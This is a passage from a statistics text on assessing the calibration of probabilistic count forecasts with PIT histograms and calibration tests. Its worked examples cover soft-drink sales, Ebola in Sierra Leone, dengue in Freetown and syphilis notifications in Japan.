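A longer series helps, but halving the relative noise takes four times as many weeks. Held and Meyer (2018), in *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data*, compared several models on 213 one-week-ahead forecasts of influenza-like illness in Switzerland. If the forecasts were calibrated, each bar of a ten-bar histogram would have an expected count of 21 and a standard deviation of 4.4, so counts from 13 to 30 would be ordinary. They saw no clear evidence of miscalibration, but four of their six methods had a distinct peak in the first bar, which they took as some evidence of bias or of forecasts that are too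 narrow.

### Why the non-randomised histogram varies less

With the randomised PIT, the variance of an observation's contribution to a bar comes partly from the count and partly from the random draw. The non-randomised histogram averages over the random draws, which removes their part of the variance, so its bar heights are at least as stable.

The effect is largest for low counts. If a product's weekly sales are Poisson with mean 1 and the forecast is that same distribution every week, only weeks without a sale contribute to the bar from 0.2 to 0.3, and each adds 0.1/0.368 = 0.27. Among 100 weeks, about 37 have no sale, with a standard deviation of 4.8, so the bar has a mean of 37 × 0.27 = 10 and a standard deviation of 4.8 × 0.27 = 1.3, less than half the usual 3. For the negative binomial with mean 5 and k = 2, the same bar has a standard deviation of 2.6. When counts run into the hundreds,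 each observation's interval is short and most fall entirely in one bar, so the standard deviation is close to 3 again.

The soft-drink series lies between these cases. If every week had the ordinary-week forecast, the heights of the first two bars would have standard deviations of 2.7 and 2.5 weeks, compared with 3.1 for uniform values. The limits from the experiment are therefore somewhat too wide for this histogram, so it takes a larger fault than it should to push a bar outside them.

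### What the number of bars changes

With n values and J bars, the standard deviation of a bar's height relative to its expected height is √((J − 1)/n). For 104 weeks, this is 20% with five bars, 29% with ten and 43% with twenty. Fewer bars are less noisy, but each covers a wider range of probabilities, so the best number of bars depends on the fault being checked for. The table shows how many standard deviations each of two faults would move an end bar. The too-wide forecast with k = 1 from the simulation lowers the first bar, and four more outcomes than expected above the forecasts' 99% points raise the last bar.

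| Bars | Weeks expected per bar | Standard deviation | Too-wide forecast | Four extra extreme outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.8 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 10.4 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

A hump spreads over several bars, so wider bars each collect more of it, but they also group extreme outcomes with ordinary ones. An analyst who tries several numbers of bars and shows the flattest histogram can make a poor forecast look good, so it is better to fix the number beforehand. Ten is the usual choice. A common rule, the square root of the number of observations, also gives about 10 for 104 weeks, and an early version of the PIT function in scoringutils used it as the default, according to RDocumentation.

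### Chi-square limits

The R package coconots, which fits autoregressive models to count series, draws limits on the histogram based on the chi-square test. For each bar, this test squares the difference between the observed and expected number of observations and divides by the expected number, then sums the results over all bars. With ten bars and independent uniform values, the sum averages 9 and exceeds 16.9 in 5% of cases.

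The code in Huth's *Probability Integral Transform Based Model Assessment Procedure* sets the limits for bar heights at 1/J ± √(q/n)/J, where J is the number of bars, n is the number of observations, and q is 16.9 for ten bars. For 104 weeks, the limits are 0.060 and 0.140. The documentation describes them as approximately 95% confidence intervals, but they are narrower than the range that Jia and colleagues found for the middle 90% of bar heights.

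The formula gives the deviation that each bar would have if all ten deviated by the same amount and the chi-square total were exactly 16.9. If every bar lies within the limits, the test can't reject the forecasts, but a bar outside them doesn't necessarily lead to rejection. For 104 independent uniform values, each bar has a 19% chance of lying outside the limits, and about 86% of histograms have at least one bar outside, so treating any such bar as evidence of a fault would reject most good forecasts. If one bar is tall and the other nine are equal, the tall bar must contain at least 23 weeks for the test to reject.

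The non-randomised histogram has the opposite effect, lowering the chi-square total. When the forecast is the correct negative binomial with mean 5 and k = 2, the total averages 6.2 instead of 9. When it is the correct Poisson with mean 1, the total averages 2.4 and almost never exceeds the rejection threshold of 16.9. The example in the package's documentation simulates 100 counts with a mean of about 1.7, so it is much closer to the Poisson case.

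As Huth explains in *Package {coconots}*, the package also returns a p-value for the test. The 2023 code computes it as the probability of a total *below* the observed one, which is 1 minus the usual p-value. In that version, a value near 1 suggests misfit and a value near 0 suggests a very flat histogram.

### Tests based on scores and exceedances

The chi-square test uses only the heights of the histogram bars. Wei and Held published tests for count forecasts in 2014 that use the forecasts and outcomes directly. The R package surveillance implements the score-based ones, which are documented in *Calibration Tests for Poisson or Negative Binomial Predictions*. A score is a penalty for a forecast given the outcome, and the forecast implies how large that penalty should be on average. If the actual penalties are much larger or smaller than expected, the forecasts are miscalibrated.

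The Dawid–Sebastiani score needs only the forecast's mean μ and variance σ². It equals 2 log σ + (y − μ)²/σ². (Held and Meyer print a minus sign before the second term, which would reward large errors.) The test works as follows for Poisson forecasts:

1. For each count, compute the squared error divided by the variance, e = (y − μ)²/μ. If the forecast is right, e averages 1 and has variance 2 + 1/μ.
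2. Standardise it as (e − 1)/√(2 + 1/μ).
3. Add up these values and divide by the square root of the number of forecasts to get z, which is approximately standard normal if the forecasts are right.

win-builder's *Calibration tests for Poisson or NegBin predictions* (2024) gives results for six counts, 0, 0, 2, 14, 5 and 63, with forecast means of 0.1, 1, 3, 6, 3.14 and 100. A comment in the code indicates that the counts came from negative binomial distributions with k = 0.5. For the Poisson forecasts, the count of 14 has e = 64/6 = 10.7 and contributes 6.6, the count of 63 contributes 9.0, and the other four together contribute −0.6. The total of 14.9, divided by √6, gives z = 6.1. Under the negative binomial forecast with k = 0.5, the variance for a mean of 100 is 20,100 instead of 100, so a count of 63 is unremarkable.

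| Score | Poisson | Negative binomial, k = 0.5 | Negative binomial, k from 0.1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Sebastiani | 6.08 | −0.47 | 2.81 |
| Logarithmic | 5.96 | 0.40 | 2.77 |
| Ranked probability | 4.46 | −0.44 | 2.57 |

The logarithmic score is minus the log of the probability that the forecast gave to the observed count. A large positive z means the errors are larger than the forecasts imply, because the forecasts are too narrow or off-centre, and a large negative z means the forecasts are too wide. The ranked probability score reacts least to the two surprising counts, which agrees with Held and Meyer's remark that it is less sensitive to extreme observations. Six counts are too few for the normal approximation to be accurate, but with z = 6 there is little doubt that the errors are larger than the forecasts imply.

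Wei and Held checked the tests on simulated forecasts. All of the tests rejected calibrated forecasts about as often as they should and had sufficient power against miscalibrated ones. The tests also readily detected miscalibrated forecasts of weekly meningococcal disease cases in Germany from 2001 to 2006.

Suppose, as a rough calculation for a series as short as the soft-drink sales, that the forecasts are Poisson with the correct mean of 10 but the true variance is 15. With the normal approximation, the Dawid–Sebastiani test at the 5% level detects the excess variance in about 84% of series with 104 weeks and about 45% of those with 26 weeks. In a ten-bar histogram of 104 weeks, the two end bars would hold about 15 weeks each instead of 10, which is within the range of chance for a single bar. At this length, the test is therefore likely to detect a fault that a careful reader of the histogram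 would attribute to chance.

This score combines errors in the forecast's centre and width, so the two can cancel. If sales are Poisson with mean 5 and the forecast has mean 7 and variance 9, the expected squared error is 5 + 2² = 9, which equals the forecast variance. The score test therefore has no discrepancy to detect, although the PIT histogram slopes down to the right.

Wei and Held's other tests use conditional exceedance probabilities, which measure how often outcomes exceed a chosen point of the forecast among forecasts of a similar level. Such tests easily detect the error of the earlier forecaster who alternated between means of 3 and 7 when weekly cases always had a mean of 5. Over all weeks, cases exceed her forecast mean 43% of the time, not far from the 38% that her forecasts imply. But they exceed it 73% of the time instead of 35% in weeks with a forecast of 3, and 13% instead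 of 40% in weeks with a forecast of 7.

### Estimating the parameters from the same weeks

All these calculations assume that the forecasts are fixed before the outcomes. Jia and colleagues estimated six parameters from the 104 weeks and drew the histogram for the same weeks. Each weekly forecast uses only earlier sales, but its parameters come from the whole series. They also used these data to choose the model from 14 candidates, which combined two distributions with seven patterns of dependence.

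Estimating parameters flattens the histogram, much as it made the leave-one-out values of the 20 normal measurements too even. If a forecaster estimates the mean of 100 normal outcomes from the outcomes themselves, the standard deviation of the count in the first of ten bars falls from 3 to about 2.4, by a large-sample approximation. If she also estimates the variance, it falls to 1.8, because the forecasts then also have about the right width for this sample.

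Estimating parameters from the data affects tests too. *Goodness-of-Fit Testing for Count Time Series* (Weiß, 2017) mentions the Poisson index of dispersion, the ratio of the variance to the mean, as a feature for testing a count distribution. If the analyst has chosen k so that the model's variance matches the data, a test based on this index can't detect a misfit. The Dawid–Sebastiani test has the same problem, because the average of e is then close to 1 even if the distribution has the wrong shape. For an ordinary chi-square test with ten bars and six estimated parameters, the correct 5% limit is between 7.8 and 16.9, depending on how the analyst estimates the parameters.

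The flat histogram for the negative binomial is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Any unevenness that remains after fitting, as in the generalised Poisson histogram, deserves more attention than the same unevenness would in a genuine forecast. A simulation gives limits that allow for the estimation and for the discreteness of counts:

1. Simulate a series of 104 weeks from the fitted model, with the same weeks of offers.
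2. Fit the model to the simulated series and draw its non-randomised histogram.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the heights for each bar.

If the analyst selected the model from several candidates, step 2 should include the selection. For a Bayesian model, this means 1,000 posterior fits, and sequential forecasting often takes less computation.

### When the forecast distribution comes from a small sample

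If an analyst estimates the forecast CDF from earlier data and applies it to new outcomes, the histogram becomes more uneven. *Why Empirical p-Values Are Not Uniform* (Lis, 2026) studies this effect for continuous outcomes. Its main application is bank risk models, where the PIT value of a new outcome is roughly its rank among past observations, the reference sample.

If all m new outcomes share one reference sample of n observations, chance variation in both samples adds to the deviations from uniformity, and their scale grows from √(1/m) to √(1/m + 1/n). With 100 new outcomes, the standard deviation of a histogram bar rises from 3 to 4.2 if there are 100 reference values, or to 5.2 if there are 50. Collecting more outcomes doesn't remove the variation from the reference sample. In simulations with 252 reference values, the usual Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for uniformity rejected correct models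 too often, and its statistic behaved almost exactly like that of the two-sample version.

When each outcome has its own independent reference sample, the errors average out and the ordinary limits are approximately right. The same is true of the simulation error when a Bayesian forecaster simulates new draws for each week. But if she fits the model once and never updates it, an error in the estimated sales level affects all her forecasts, as a shared reference sample would.

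The number of draws also affects the heights of the bars. With 20 draws per forecast and a continuous outcome, the share of draws below the outcome can take 21 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. The first of ten bars covers three of these values (0, 0.05 and 0.1) and every other bar covers two, so a perfect forecast has 14% of its outcomes in the first bar. With 19 draws there are 20 possible values, two for each bar, and the false peak disappears.

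Lis also examined rolling windows, in which the reference sample is always the last n observations. Each outcome then joins the reference sample for the next ones, so a very high value gets a high percentile and lowers the percentiles of those that follow. This makes the PIT values dependent and their distribution too even. The effect is weak when the test period is much shorter than the window, but when the two are about equally long, the test statistic is almost unrelated to the one computed from the exact percentiles.

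### Rare events in a short test

The tails are the hardest part of a forecast to check in a short series. In *Bayesian Deep Count Regression and Anomaly Detection*, Huang, Chen and Scott (2026) forecast weekly counts from GDELT, a database of political events extracted from news reports, and flagged any week whose count exceeded the 97.5% point of the posterior predictive distribution. To test this rule, they simulated two series, one dense and one with many zeros, and held out the last 50 weeks.

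A perfect forecast exceeds its 97.5% point in 2.5% of weeks, which is 1.25 weeks out of 50. The number of exceedances has a binomial distribution:

| Exceedances in 50 weeks | Probability for a calibrated forecast | Difference from 2.5%, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 36% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 23% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 9% | 3.5 |
| 4 or more | 4% | 5.5 or more |

Huang and colleagues measured calibration by the absolute difference in the last column. The true model, which generated the data, had three exceedances on the dense series and none on the sparse one. On the dense series, a simple model that used only the last two weeks of that series had one exceedance and so scored better than the true model. A forecaster who always issued far too wide distributions would have no exceedances and would also beat the true model on the dense series.

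Whole-number outcomes usually exceed the 97.5% point of a correct forecast less than 2.5% of the time. For a Poisson forecast with mean 1, the 97.5% point is 3, and sales exceed it with probability 1.9%. Even when this forecast is correct, sales never exceed 3 in 38% of 50-week tests.

Fifty weeks are enough to catch gross errors. One neural network model had ten exceedances on the dense series, which a calibrated forecast would have less than once in a million tests. But fifty weeks are too few to separate good forecasts from moderately poor ones. The paper's preferred model had the same number of exceedances as the true model on both series, which the paper cites as a sign that its upper tail was neither too liberal nor too conservative. However, a forecaster whose true exceedance rate was 5%, twice the stated rate, would still have two or fewer exceedances in 54% of 50-week tests. To detect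 that error with 80% probability, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 310 weeks, or six years.

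## Ebola cases in Sierra Leone: forecasts for several weeks ahead

The soft-drink forecasts were for one week ahead. In an epidemic, a health ministry deciding how many hospital beds to open needs forecasts for several weeks ahead, which are harder to check because successive forecasts cover much of the same period. During the 2013–16 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which had almost 30,000 reported cases and more than 10,000 deaths, Funk and colleagues published weekly forecasts from 28 November 2014. Their paper *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* evaluates the forecasts for Western Area, the part of Sierra Leone that includes the capital, Freetown.

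### The transmission model and its rivals

The model divides the population into people who can catch the disease, people infected but not yet infectious, infectious people, and people who have recovered or died. The average incubation period is fixed at 9.4 days. The logarithm of the transmission rate follows a random walk, moving up or down by a random step each day. These steps represent changes in behaviour and public health measures that the data didn't record. Reported cases follow a negative binomial distribution around the number the model generates, but the software used a normal approximation, which may cause errors at low counts.

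The model has four unknown parameters with uniform priors: the initial reproduction number (the average number of people whom one case infects), the number of infectious people at the start, the overdispersion of the reports and the size of the random steps. Each week Funk and colleagues refitted the model by MCMC to all cases so far and kept 5,000 posterior draws. They simulated the epidemic forward from each draw for up to ten weeks, and the simulated counts formed the posterior predictive distribution for each week. The median estimate of the reproduction number fell from 2.9 in August 2014 to 0.9 in early December and 0.3 in early February.

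The same fits were turned into forecasts in 16 ways. The simulations could include random variation in infections and reporting or leave it out. They could start from the last week of data or the week before. The transmission rate could continue its random walk, stay at its last value, or stay at its average over the last two or three weeks.

They also fitted three simpler models. The deterministic model kept the same disease stages but had a constant transmission rate. The "unfocused" model assumed that weekly cases would stay at their current level. The third was a Bayesian autoregressive model with no epidemiological component.

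### Calibration at each horizon

The epidemic lasted 27 weeks and the forecasts started in week 3, which gave 24 forecasts one week ahead, 23 two weeks ahead, 22 three weeks ahead and 21 four weeks ahead. For each model and horizon, Funk and colleagues computed the randomised PIT values, applied the Anderson–Darling test of uniformity, and averaged the p-values over ten sets of random draws. They took an average of 0.1 or more as no evidence of miscalibration and 0.01 or less as good evidence of it. The randomisation added little noise, as the standard deviation of the p-value was at most 0.003.

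They averaged the same measure of bias that scoringutils uses, so a positive value means that forecasts were too high. Their measure of sharpness is the median distance of the simulated counts from their own median, divided by 0.675. For a normal distribution this equals the standard deviation, and a lower value means a sharper forecast. The results for one, two and three weeks ahead were:

| Model | p-value | Bias | Spread, in cases | Ranked probability score |
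|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best transmission variant | 0.26, 0.14, 0.03 | 0.13, 0.20, 0.30 | 91, 150, 230 | 31, 50, 81 |
| Autoregressive | 0.10, 0.03, 0.02 | −0.17, −0.18, −0.17 | 61, 77, 90 | 31, 43, 53 |
| Deterministic | 0.03, <0.01, <0.01 | 0.24, 0.35, 0.45 | 340, 400, 490 | 97, 120, 160 |
| Unfocused | all <0.01 | −0.02, −0.04, −0.06 | 41, 42, 44 | 35, 48, 60 |

The best transmission variant left out random variation and kept the transmission rate at its last value. Its forecasts showed no evidence of miscalibration up to two weeks ahead, some at three weeks, and good evidence at four. The variant the team published during the epidemic, which included random variation, had p-values of 0.02, 0.02 and then below 0.01. The ranking of the variants hardly changed from early in the outbreak, so the team concluded that checking the forecasts during the outbreak would have led them to a better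 variant.

A bias of 0.30 means that the midpoints of the PIT intervals averaged 0.35 instead of 0.5. The paper describes this as 30% overestimation, but the bias isn't a percentage of cases. The forecasts were too high because transmission fell over the epidemic and the model didn't project this decline. The logarithmic scale also allowed very high transmission rates.

The best variant's forecasts were probably also too wide. For a correct normal forecast, the average distance between the outcome and the forecast median is about 0.8 standard deviations. The best variant's average distances were 42, 65 and 93 cases, only 0.4 to 0.5 times the spread in the table, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 times for the autoregressive model. This comparison is rough because a few weeks with many cases dominate the averages, but forecasts that were too wide would explain why leaving out the random variation helped.

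Funk and colleagues recommend comparing scores only among well-calibrated models. This rule favours the transmission model. The ranked probability score, for which lower is better, favours the autoregressive model for forecasts two or more weeks ahead. With so few forecasts, the difference between p-values of 0.14 and 0.03 is a weak reason to prefer the transmission model despite its worse score.

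### Why each horizon needs its own histogram

The unfocused model assumes no change, so its forecasts are too low while an epidemic rises and too high while it falls, yet its average bias was close to zero. Faults at different horizons can also offset each other. For example, if normal forecasts have a standard deviation 50% too large one week ahead and 30% too small four weeks ahead, the end bars of a ten-bar histogram have a height of 0.03 for the one-week forecasts and 0.18 for the four-week forecasts. In a histogram that combines equal numbers of both, all ten bars lie between 0.08 and 0.11.

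Pooling also counts the same outcome several times. If cases jump in week 12, the forecasts made in weeks 8 to 11 all miss the jump and put four values in the last bar of the histogram. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* recommends also inspecting average scores by horizon, because scores for longer horizons vary more and can dominate the overall average.

### Overlapping forecasts

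Plotting a separate histogram for each horizon doesn't remove the dependence between forecasts at the same horizon. Suppose the logarithm of weekly cases follows a random walk and the forecaster issues the correct distribution. The error of a forecast from week 10 for week 14 is the sum of the steps in weeks 11 to 14, and the error of the next forecast, from week 11 for week 15, is the sum of the steps in weeks 12 to 15. The two errors share three of their four steps, so their correlation is 3/4. The correlation falls to 1/2 for forecasts issued two weeks apart, 1/4 for those three weeks apart, and zero for those four or more weeks apart.

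Each PIT value is still uniformly distributed, but neighbouring values are similar, so the histogram is more uneven than it would be with independent values. The next table shows how this affects the average PIT value for the numbers of forecasts in the Ebola study. The third column gives the number of independent values whose average would be equally precise. The last column shows how often a test at the 5% level that assumes independence would reject correct forecasts.

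| Weeks ahead | Forecasts | Equivalent independent values | Correct forecasts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 5% |
| 2 | 23 | 12 | 16% |
| 3 | 22 | 8 | 24% |
| 4 | 21 | 6 | 31% |

The Anderson–Darling test also assumes independence, so part of the fall in the Ebola p-values may come from the overlap. At three weeks, the best variant's bias of 0.30 corresponds to an average PIT value of about 0.35. If the 22 PIT values were independent, correct forecasts would produce an average this far from 0.5 about 1.5% of the time. With the overlap in the random-walk example, this would happen about 15% of the time. The forecasts probably were too high, since the error has a known cause, but the tests overstate the strength of the evidence from 22 outcomes. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, which Funk later co-wrote, advises against most such tests.

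Bröcker (2018) demonstrated the problem in *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence*, using a simulated continuous series in which each value is 0.95 times the previous one plus random noise. The forecasts were correct by construction, and each consisted of seven simulated outcomes. Bröcker plotted how often the true outcome took each possible rank among the seven, as a histogram with eight bars. For 100 forecasts ten steps ahead, the ordinary chi-square test gave a p-value of 0.0019 and would have wrongly rejected the forecasts, while a test that allowed for the dependence gave 0.72.

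The corrected test relies on the fact that the ranks of correct forecasts L steps ahead are independent if they are at least L steps apart. For PIT values u_t, a simple version that looks only for a slope in the histogram works like this:

1. Compute z_t = √12 (u_t − 0.5), which has mean 0 and variance 1 if the forecasts are right.
2. Add up the z_t and divide by √n, where n is the number of forecasts.
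3. For each gap l from 1 to L − 1, add up the products z_t z_(t+l) and divide by n. Add these results together, double the total and add 1. This estimates the variance of the sum in step 2.
4. Square the sum, divide by the estimated variance, and compare the result with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom.

Bröcker's full version can test for several shapes at once, such as a slope and a U. In 1,000 simulated series with 400 forecasts each, its p-values were uniform, as they should be, while those of the ordinary test were too low. With only 21 forecasts, though, the variance estimate in step 3 is very noisy and can be negative. The effect of allowing for dependence also varies between series. For 300 forecasts from a simulation of fluid flow, 20 time units ahead, it changed the p-value only from 0.27 to 0.33.

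Knüppel (2015), in *Evaluating the Calibration of Multi-Step-Ahead Density Forecasts Using Raw Moments*, criticises some earlier tests that allow for dependence between PIT values for having little power, and others for rejecting correct forecasts at the wrong rate even in large samples. He proposes a test based on the moments of the PIT values that uses standard critical values.

### PIT values in time order

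A plot of the PIT values in time order can reveal errors that a histogram hides. Suppose a forecaster predicts weekly cases one week ahead during an epidemic that peaks in week 10, and her forecasts react too slowly. Her PIT values might be:

| Weeks | PIT values |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.55, 0.68, 0.83, 0.91, 0.97, 0.88, 0.76, 0.72, 0.61, 0.52 |
| 11 to 20 | 0.44, 0.33, 0.21, 0.12, 0.04, 0.07, 0.18, 0.26, 0.37, 0.48 |

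A ten-bar histogram of these values is flat, with two values in each bar. However, the first ten values in time order are all above 0.5, and the next ten are all below it. If one-week forecasts are correct, each value is equally likely to be above or below 0.5, whatever the previous one was. The chance of 20 values switching sides at most once is then about 1 in 26,000.

Runs of PIT values on the same side of 0.5 are harder to interpret at longer horizons, because correct forecasts can also produce long runs. In the random-walk example, neighbouring four-week PIT values fall on opposite sides of 0.5 only 23% of the time, so an average run lasts more than four weeks, compared with two if the values were independent. Plotting every fourth value avoids this by giving four plots of independent values, but for the Ebola forecasts each plot would have only five or six points.

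A calibration test run only at the end of the epidemic can also miss a fault. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, describe a forecaster whose bias changes direction halfway through the year, so that the PIT values for the full year look uniform. If she tests every week and stops when she finds a problem, an ordinary p-value is no longer valid, because repeated testing raises the probability of a false alarm.

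Their solution works like a bet against the forecasts. The analyst starts with a capital of 1. Before each outcome, she chooses a probability density on the interval from 0 to 1, and after it she multiplies her capital by the density at the new PIT value. If the forecasts are calibrated one step ahead, the expected multiplier is 1, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. She can therefore check the capital every week and reject the forecasts as soon as it reaches 20.

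The density 2u is a bet that forecasts are too low, because it multiplies the capital by more than 1 when the PIT value is above 0.5. In the 20-week epidemic, the first value multiplies the capital by 1.10 and the second by 1.36. The capital passes 20 in week 7 and reaches 43 in week 10. Then the forecasts become too high, and the capital falls to 0.004 by week 20. An analyst who looked only at the final capital would miss the fault. The analyst can't know which density will increase the capital, and Arnold and colleagues say that the difficult part is choosing one that detects faults well.

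For forecasts h weeks ahead, the method makes a separate series of bets on every h-th value and averages the capital. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) gives a stricter rule for stopping in this case. The average of the highest capital each series has reached must exceed 20 × e × log h, where e is about 2.718 and log is the natural logarithm. For forecasts four weeks ahead, this threshold is about 75. With the density 2u, six values can multiply the capital by at most 64, so that bet could never lead to a rejection in an epidemic as short as the one in Western Area.

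Grob and colleagues applied the method to longer series of monthly inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland, at horizons from 1 to 12 months. Calibration failures were concentrated in distinct episodes. Bayesian models that forecast several economic series together were overconfident during the global financial crisis in the United States and during the post-pandemic inflation surge in the euro area. Simple models, such as one that forecast no change, were mostly well calibrated.

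### Recalibrating forecasts from past PIT values

If a forecaster keeps making the same mistakes, we can use her past PIT values to correct new forecasts. In *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics*, Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld (2022) replace the forecast CDF P(y) with G(P(y)), where G is the CDF of the past PIT values. If 20% of past outcomes exceeded the 90% points of their forecasts, the corrected forecast gives a 20% chance of exceeding the original forecast's 90% point.

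Their forecasts were for a percentage, but the same rule works for counts if G comes from the non-randomised PIT. In the simulation with 200 counts, the Poisson forecast with mean 5 gave a count of zero a 0.7% chance and counts of 9 or more a 7% chance. In the long run, G corrects these to the true probabilities, 8.2% and 17%. This correction is exact because the forecast was the same every time. When forecasts vary, G corrects only their average error.

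Rumack and colleagues also show how much the correction raises the average log score. If the PIT values have density g, and those of the new forecasts have the same distribution, the gain is the integral of g(u) log g(u) from 0 to 1. For g(u) = 2u, the gain is 0.19, so the corrected forecasts give the outcomes about 21% more probability on geometric average. For uniform PIT values, the gain is zero.

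Forecast errors change with the phase of an epidemic. Some forecasters predict too little change from one week to the next, so their forecasts are too low before the peak and too high after it. A single correction based on the whole season would average over both errors. Because a forecaster often can't tell whether the peak has passed, Rumack and colleagues base the correction on calendar weeks. To correct a forecast made in week 6, for example, they use the PIT values from weeks 3 to 9 of other seasons.

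The correction was tested on 27 forecasters of influenza in the United States over nine seasons, from 2010–11 to 2018–19. Each forecaster predicted the percentage of outpatient visits with influenza-like illness, one to four weeks ahead, for the whole country and ten regions. Pooling PIT values across these 11 places gave about 600 for each correction. The final correction was a weighted combination of a smoothed empirical CDF, a fitted beta distribution and no correction.

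For forecasts one to four weeks ahead, the combination improved the log score of almost all forecasters, on average by about as much as shortening the horizon by one week. The PIT values became almost uniform for all but two forecasters, both of which did worse than always giving every outcome the same probability. The beta version needed only two other seasons of data (about 150 PIT values) to improve the average score, while the empirical CDF needed four.

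The correction was less reliable for the timing and height of the seasonal peak, and improved the scores of only about three quarters of the forecasters. Late in the season, after the peak has passed, the forecast gives almost all its probability to the correct value. Its PIT value is then about 0.5, which looks like a sign that the forecasts are too wide. Fitting the correction to these values makes earlier forecasts too confident.

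The experiment held out one season at a time, so it corrected forecasts for 2012–13 using PIT values from later seasons. This breaks Dawid's "no peeping" rule, and the gains might be smaller for a forecaster who has only earlier seasons. The method also assumes that a forecaster's errors repeat from year to year, but a new outbreak such as Ebola in Western Area had no earlier seasons. Rumack and colleagues suggest choosing past forecasts by another feature, such as whether cases are rising or falling, but say this may be difficult in practice.

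Another option is to update the correction as outcomes arrive. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* adjusts the correction after each outcome in the direction that would have most improved the latest forecast's log score. For exchange rates and US inflation, this generally made the PIT values more uniform but improved accuracy mainly where the original forecasts were miscalibrated.

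Such a correction responds to a change only after the change has affected the PIT values. In the 20-week example, a correction based on all 20 values would change nothing, because the histogram is flat. If a forecaster noticed in the first ten weeks that her forecasts were too low, she might replace P(y) with its square, which shifts them upwards. By the same calculation as for the bet above, this would multiply the forecast probability of the first ten outcomes by about 43. If she kept the correction after the peak, it would divide the forecast probability of the next ten outcomes by about 11,000. To reduce the delay, the paper also uses features of the current forecast, such as its shape, to predict the correction needed.

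### Dengue in Freetown: quiet months and outbreaks

Correcting or checking forecasts by phase requires enough data from each phase. *Probabilistic forecasting of monthly dengue cases using epidemiological and climate signals* covers 120 months of dengue cases in Freetown, from 2015 to 2024, with a monthly mean of 20 and a variance of 332. The models aren't Bayesian, and most of them issue plug-in forecasts. Every month, the researchers refitted each model to the data so far and forecast one, two and three months ahead. They drew a randomised PIT histogram for each model and horizon.

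Comparing all the models on the same months left only 32 forecasts at each horizon. A ten-bar histogram would have about three values per bar, with a standard deviation of 1.7 even if the values were independent, so it could show only large faults. The negative binomial regression had such a fault. Its 90% intervals contained 18, 20 and 17 of the 32 outcomes at the three horizons, when about 29 were expected. The INGARCH model's intervals contained 28, 31 and 28, and it had the best average log score at every horizon. The median width of its 90% intervals fell from 53 cases to 32 and then 30.5 as the horizon lengthened. Uncertainty usually grows with the horizon, so this narrowing deserves a separate check.

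The researchers also used PIT values to recalibrate a neural network's forecasts. They learned the correction only from forecasts within the data available at the time, so they kept to the sequential order, unlike in the influenza experiment. After recalibration, the 90% intervals contained 29, 31 and all 32 outcomes. The 50% intervals contained 21, 21 and 17, which suggests that the forecasts for one and two months ahead may have been somewhat too wide.

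The researchers then separated outbreak months, with more than about 33 cases, from quiet months. There were only 6, 8 and 8 outbreak months at the three horizons, and the researchers treat these results as descriptive. The INGARCH model's 90% intervals for one month ahead contained all six outbreak counts. Intervals with true 90% coverage would do so 53% of the time, and intervals with only 75% coverage would do so 18% of the time.

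High coverage can also come from intervals too wide to be useful. A model based on how infections generate new infections covered all six outbreaks too, but its 90% intervals had a median width of 363 cases. Adding climate data to this model raised the median width to 1,061.

The study split its scores and coverage into outbreak and quiet months, but not its PIT histograms. A PIT histogram for outbreak months would be misleading even with many more of them, because the split depends on the outcome. Suppose monthly cases always follow a negative binomial distribution with the mean and variance of the Freetown series, and the forecaster issues exactly that distribution. Counts above 33 all have PIT values above about 0.8, so the forecasts look far too low in outbreaks and too high in quiet months, although they match the true distribution. A fair split uses only what the forecaster knew when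 issuing the forecast, such as the season, the latest count or the forecast mean.

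## Syphilis notifications in Japan: many zeros, pooled histograms and national totals

The Ebola and dengue studies had between 21 and 32 forecasts at each horizon, so chance could explain much of what their checks found. *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts* (Huang, 2026) had almost 32,000 forecasts for each disease. Chance matters much less with so many forecasts, which makes it easier to see the faults that a PIT histogram misses regardless of sample size.

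Doctors in Japan must report every diagnosed case of certain infectious diseases. Huang forecast the weekly notifications of four of them in each of the 47 prefectures, Japan's regional units, for 677 weeks from January 2012 to December 2024:

| Disease | Prefecture-weeks without a case | Mean count | Largest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syphilis | 45% | 2.75 | 99 |
| EHEC (a severe *E. coli* infection) | 55% | 1.51 | 216 |
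| Legionellosis | 59% | 0.74 | 40 |
| Amebiasis | 78% | 0.34 | 13 |

In Huang's model each count has a negative binomial distribution. A neural network computes its mean and its k from the time of year and from recent counts in the prefecture, the five nearest prefectures and the whole country. Huang refitted the network once a year by maximum likelihood, so its forecasts are plug-in forecasts. Huang compared the model with others, including a Bayesian zero-inflated negative binomial regression with random effects for prefectures and weeks. The Bayesian regression was run only on syphilis because it takes so long to compute.

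### Pooling the prefectures

Huang pooled the randomised PIT values of the one-week syphilis forecasts from all prefectures and weeks. The share of values at or below any given point differed from the uniform share by at most 0.011, which is tiny in practical terms. If the 31,819 values were independent, the usual 5% test would reject the forecasts for any difference above about 0.008. But they aren't independent, and Huang treats the 0.011 only as a description.

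The pooled values show little about any one place. Tokyo accounted for 26% of syphilis notifications in 2022 to 2024 but supplies only one PIT value in 47. If every count in Tokyo had been above its forecast median, the pooled share of values at or below 0.5 would have fallen from 0.500 to 0.489, a change as large as the biggest difference Huang found. There is no sign that the one-week forecasts for Tokyo were this bad, but the pooled plot can't rule it out. The four-week forecasts did lag behind the growth of 2021 to 2023. In Huang's plots for four prefectures, including Tokyo, most counts from those years lie in the upper half of the forecast interval.

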